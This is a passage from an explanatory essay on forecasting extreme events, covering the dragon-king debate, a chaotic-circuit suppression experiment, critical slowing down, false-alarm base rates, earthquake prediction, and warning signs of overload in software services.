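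They then fitted the curve to all 1,543 drawdowns of the Nasdaq index, and almost all of the largest 10% deviated from it. When they fitted it only to the tail, none of the largest drawdowns stood out. Similarly, an earlier fit to all the insured losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004 made two of the three largest look like outliers, but all three (Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center) lay within the 95% interval of a power law fitted to the tail.

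Sornette and Ouillon replied that the different fits prove that two regimes exist, and that the largest 10% of drawdowns come from another mechanism. This does not follow, because a single heavy-tailed distribution can also look like two regimes when it is fitted with a curve whose tail is too light. Their claim would also count about 150 events as dragon-kings, instead of a handful of crashes. But the critics' test did not reject every case. By Sornette and Ouillon's account, it found dragon-kings in Australian electricity prices even when Janczura and Weron fitted only the tail.

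Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, confirmed that the results of outlier tests depend heavily on the distribution assumed for the other events, although they still found significant outliers in five data sets, including nuclear accidents. A test on a few dozen events can suggest where to look for a special mechanism behind the largest ones, but separate evidence is needed to show that the mechanism exists.

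### The circuit experiment

Cavalcante, Oriá, Sornette and colleagues (2013) presented such evidence in *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*. They built two nearly identical electronic circuits, each with two voltages and a current that fluctuate chaotically. One circuit, the master, drives the other, the slave. The slave usually follows the master closely, but occasionally the two briefly diverge.

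The researchers recorded nearly a million of these bursts and measured how far apart the circuits moved in each. For small and moderate bursts, the probability density was inversely proportional to the square of the size, a power law with an α of 1. The very largest bursts formed a distinct peak, and the researchers identified them as dragon-kings.

They could forecast these bursts because they knew where the bursts began. When all the master's voltages and currents are close to zero, the circuits are at an unstable point, like a ruler balanced on a fingertip. The small mismatch between them then grows exponentially, at a rate of about 0.5 per unit of time (23.5 microseconds). At that rate, a mismatch of 0.01 would take 11 units, or about a quarter of a millisecond, to reach 2.4, where the dragon-kings begin. The burst is larger when the master's voltages and currents come closer to zero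 and stay there longer.

The forecast and the correction took four steps:

1. Measure the master's distance from zero, which has a maximum of about 4.
2. Give a warning when it falls below 0.5, a threshold that the researchers chose by trial to minimise false predictions.
3. While the warning lasts, strengthen the connection between the circuits slightly, so that the slave moves back towards the master.
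4. Remove the correction when the master moves away from zero.

Each correction was only about 3% of the system's size, and the extra connection was active 1.5% of the time. The largest bursts disappeared, while the small and moderate ones continued as before.

The experiment shows that extreme events can be predictable, but it supports Sornette's theory less clearly than it seems to. Cavalcante and colleagues note that the peak contains about as many events as the power law would have produced beyond that point if it had continued indefinitely. The dragon-kings seem to be events that would have been even larger if the circuits had not reached a physical limit. The researchers also calculate that both the power law and the peak arise from the same unstable point. Access to the right internal variable made the forecast possible, as it did for the row of sand.

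The researchers knew far more than an operator usually does. They had the equations of both circuits, knew from work in the 1990s which state caused the largest bursts, and could measure that state directly. They also had a million bursts from a system that did not change. *Chaos-on-a-chip* (2013), a statement from Duke University, says the team did not yet know where to look in other systems. *How to Control Your Dragons*, Motter's commentary on the experiment, notes that the approach best suits systems whose extreme events recur or can be modelled accurately. It adds that engineers can sometimes limit power-law events too, for example by triggering small cascades before a large one can build up.

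Later studies needed less of this knowledge, though only in simulation. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small planned disturbances to avoid extremes in a simple model from weather research, despite incomplete and imperfect observations. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) applied machine learning to several systems, including a simulation of coupled circuits like Cavalcante's. A reservoir computer is a neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output connections. Learning from data can replace some knowledge of the equations, but the data must include what leads up to an extreme event.

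### Critical slowing down

Some systems may give a warning that can be detected without knowing their equations. As a system gradually approaches a tipping point, where its present state stops being stable, the forces that return it to normal weaken, so it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. Cavalcante and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which yeast populations showed it.

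The simplest model describes a system's distance from its normal state at regular intervals:

next distance = a × present distance + random disturbance

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. If the disturbances have variance σ², the variance of the system is

σ² / (1 − a²)

and as a approaches 1, the system recovers ever more slowly and its fluctuations grow.

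| Share remaining after one step (a) | Steps until 90% of a disturbance has gone | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

In a first-order autoregressive model, raising the coefficient a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance about fourfold. Doubling the size of the random disturbances does the same without bringing the system any closer to a tipping point. An engineer should therefore look for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation, though both may also rise because the disturbances have become more correlated.

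In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings raised a more basic objection to the way researchers often test warning signs, which is to look for them in past collapses, such as lakes or fisheries that suddenly changed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, with no tipping point approaching, and examined only those that had collapsed. The usual warning signs appeared too often. A chance run of disturbances in one direction can make a system collapse, and in the records it looks much like slow recovery, one of those signs. A fair test must also include systems that did not collapse and count how often the signs appeared in them.

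### How many alarms are right

Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor gives an alarm before 90% of major outages and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and a major outage occurs in one week in 1,000. In 100,000 weeks:

- 100 weeks lead to an outage, and the monitor gives an alarm in 90 of them.
- 99,900 weeks do not, and the monitor gives an alarm in 4,995 of them.

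Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The operators would receive an alarm about every 20 weeks but a correct one about every 21 years, and by then they would probably have stopped paying attention. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

Whether such a monitor is useful depends on the cost of responding. A response that would reliably prevent the outage is worth making if it costs less than 1.8% of what the outage would cost. Adding servers for a few hours may be worth it, but closing an airport will not be. The correction in the circuit experiment was so small that false alarms hardly mattered.

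### Earthquakes

Earthquake prediction has tested these ideas for longer than any other field. In 1997 Robert Geller and three colleagues published "Earthquakes cannot be predicted" in *Science*, and in 1999 *Nature* hosted a debate on the question. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument against prediction. Earthquake energies approximately follow a power law over a huge range, which suggests that large and small earthquakes begin and spread in the same way. If so, no measurement before the rupture can reveal how large it will become.

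Li and colleagues review the opposing evidence. In 14 zones around the Pacific where one plate sinks beneath another, earthquakes above a magnitude of about 8.1 seem to follow a different distribution from smaller ones. In computer simulations, some ruptures stop by themselves, at magnitudes up to about 6 to 6.5, while others continue until a strong barrier stops them. If real faults behave like this, a great earthquake is more than a small one that happened to continue.

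That would still not be a prediction, which requires a signal that people can detect in time. Li and colleagues say only that observable precursors might exist, and admit that seismology lacks a usable framework for testing whether large earthquakes are special. The practical record supports Geller. *Extreme events and predictability of catastrophic failure in composite materials* (2012), a review from the University of Edinburgh, found that extreme earthquakes nearly always occur without obvious warning. By contrast, rock samples in laboratories often show clear precursors before they break, and authorities have evacuated people before several volcanic eruptions. Laboratory samples may give clearer warning because they are small, under controlled stress and surrounded by instruments, while a fault is deep underground.

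Seismologists have had more success forecasting rates. Earthquakes cluster in space and time, so a recent one raises the chance of another nearby. The Edinburgh review concludes that forecasts based on clustering, even those made in real time, can be significantly better than assuming that earthquakes occur at random. But the probability may still be low. Suppose a moderate earthquake raises the chance of a major one in the following week from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Even then, 99 of 100 such weeks will pass without a major earthquake. A forecast like this can justify putting rescue teams on standby, but would hardly justify evacuating a city.

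### Which software failures could give warning

None of these studies tested software services, so applying their results to software requires inference. Overload is the most promising case. In the standard queueing model of a server that can handle an average of 1,000 requests a second, with random arrivals and processing times, the average response time is 1/(1,000 − λ) seconds, where λ is the number of requests arriving per second. The queue takes about 1/(√1,000 − √λ)² seconds to settle after a small disturbance.

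| Requests per second | Average response time | Settling time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| 900 | 10 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 990 | 100 milliseconds | 40 seconds |

As the load rises from 500 to 990 requests a second, the response time grows 50-fold and the settling time more than 3,000-fold. This is critical slowing down, and operators could look for it by measuring how long a queue takes to clear after each brief surge. A simpler warning sign is how close the load is to capacity, which operators can usually measure.

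The warning appears only when a system approaches its limit gradually, and a metastable failure can happen without that. At 600 requests a second, this server recovers from small disturbances in about 20 milliseconds, so it would look healthy. But in the earlier retry example, a ten-second stop at that load left it overloaded.

Sornette's idea of synchronization suggests that operators might also watch for requests becoming more closely aligned in time. If thousands of programs retry at the same moment, they act together like strongly coupled neurons, and their combined load can far exceed any recorded in ordinary operation. An operator could make the programs less alike by having each one wait a random interval before retrying.

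The race condition behind the AWS outage of October 2025 began with an unusually long delay in one program, which a monitor could have recorded. But such delays probably occur far more often than outages, so most alarms triggered by them would have been false.

A latent logic error triggered only by one particular input gives no such signal, because handling millions of other inputs does not weaken the code. Just before the UK flight-plan system failed in August 2023, its response times and error counts probably looked like those of any other busy morning.
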